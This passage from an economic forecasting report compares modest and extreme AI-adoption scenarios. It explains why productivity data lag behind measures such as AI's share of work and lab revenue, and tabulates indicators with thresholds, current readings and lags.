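In 2027, productivity growth differs by well under one percentage point between the modest and extreme scenarios. Quarterly growth often swings by more than that, and statisticians revise the figures for years. By 2029 the gap is over four points, which would be obvious in the data, but the first full-year figures for 2029 will not come out until early 2030.

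The share of work done with AI separates the scenarios sooner. At the end of 2027, it is 2.4 times as high in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. Surveys of delegated work should reflect this difference long before GDP does, and so should lab revenue, unless prices fall so fast that revenue stays flat.

For the same reason, today's calm labour market is weak evidence against a transformation. Korinek and colleagues point out that the muted data are consistent with both a future in which AI's effects stay small and the very beginning of one in which they become extreme.

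### The signs compared

The table's first eight rows give readings to look for at the end of 2027. Their thresholds are rough judgements based on the calculations for each sign. The last three rows give readings for 2030 and use the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios. The lag is how long a change in AI's abilities or use usually takes to show up in the figure.

| Sign | Growth levels off | Fast but ordinary adoption | Transformation under way | Present reading | Lag |
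|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on the Remote Labor Index | Below 60% | 60–90% | Above 90%, with AI also doing well on broader tests | 41% | Weeks |
| Rents on older AI chips | Fall steeply | Fall slowly | Hold steady or rise while the number of chips grows fast | Up about 30% in the period to May 2026 | Days |
| Yearly growth of the labs' combined run-rate | Below 1.5 times | 1.5–2.5 times | Above 2.5 times | 2.4 times (August to October 2026) | Weeks |
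| AI's share of large customers' total costs | Below 0.3% | About 1% | Several percent | Below 0.1%, counting only Anthropic | A quarter |
| AI investment as a share of world output | Below 0.8% | 0.8–2% | Above 2% | About 0.8% | A quarter |
| Ten-year US real interest rate | About 2% | 2–3% | Above 5%, without a fiscal crisis | Around 2% for most of 2025 | None once investors expect it |
| Share of US work done with AI | About 2% | 3–4% | Above 5% | 1.4% (estimate for mid-2026) | Months |
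| Hiring and pay in exposed jobs | Hiring of young workers recovers | Hiring of young workers stays weak, pay changes little | Hiring and pay fall behind for all ages | Weaker hiring of young workers | 1–2 years |
| US unemployment | 4–5% | 4–5% | Up to 12% | 4.2% (June 2026) | 1–3 years |
| Points AI adds to yearly productivity growth | 0.3 | 1.5 | More than 4 | Too small to measure | 2–4 years |
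| Labour's share of US income | 59% | 56% | 45% | About 60% | 2–5 years |
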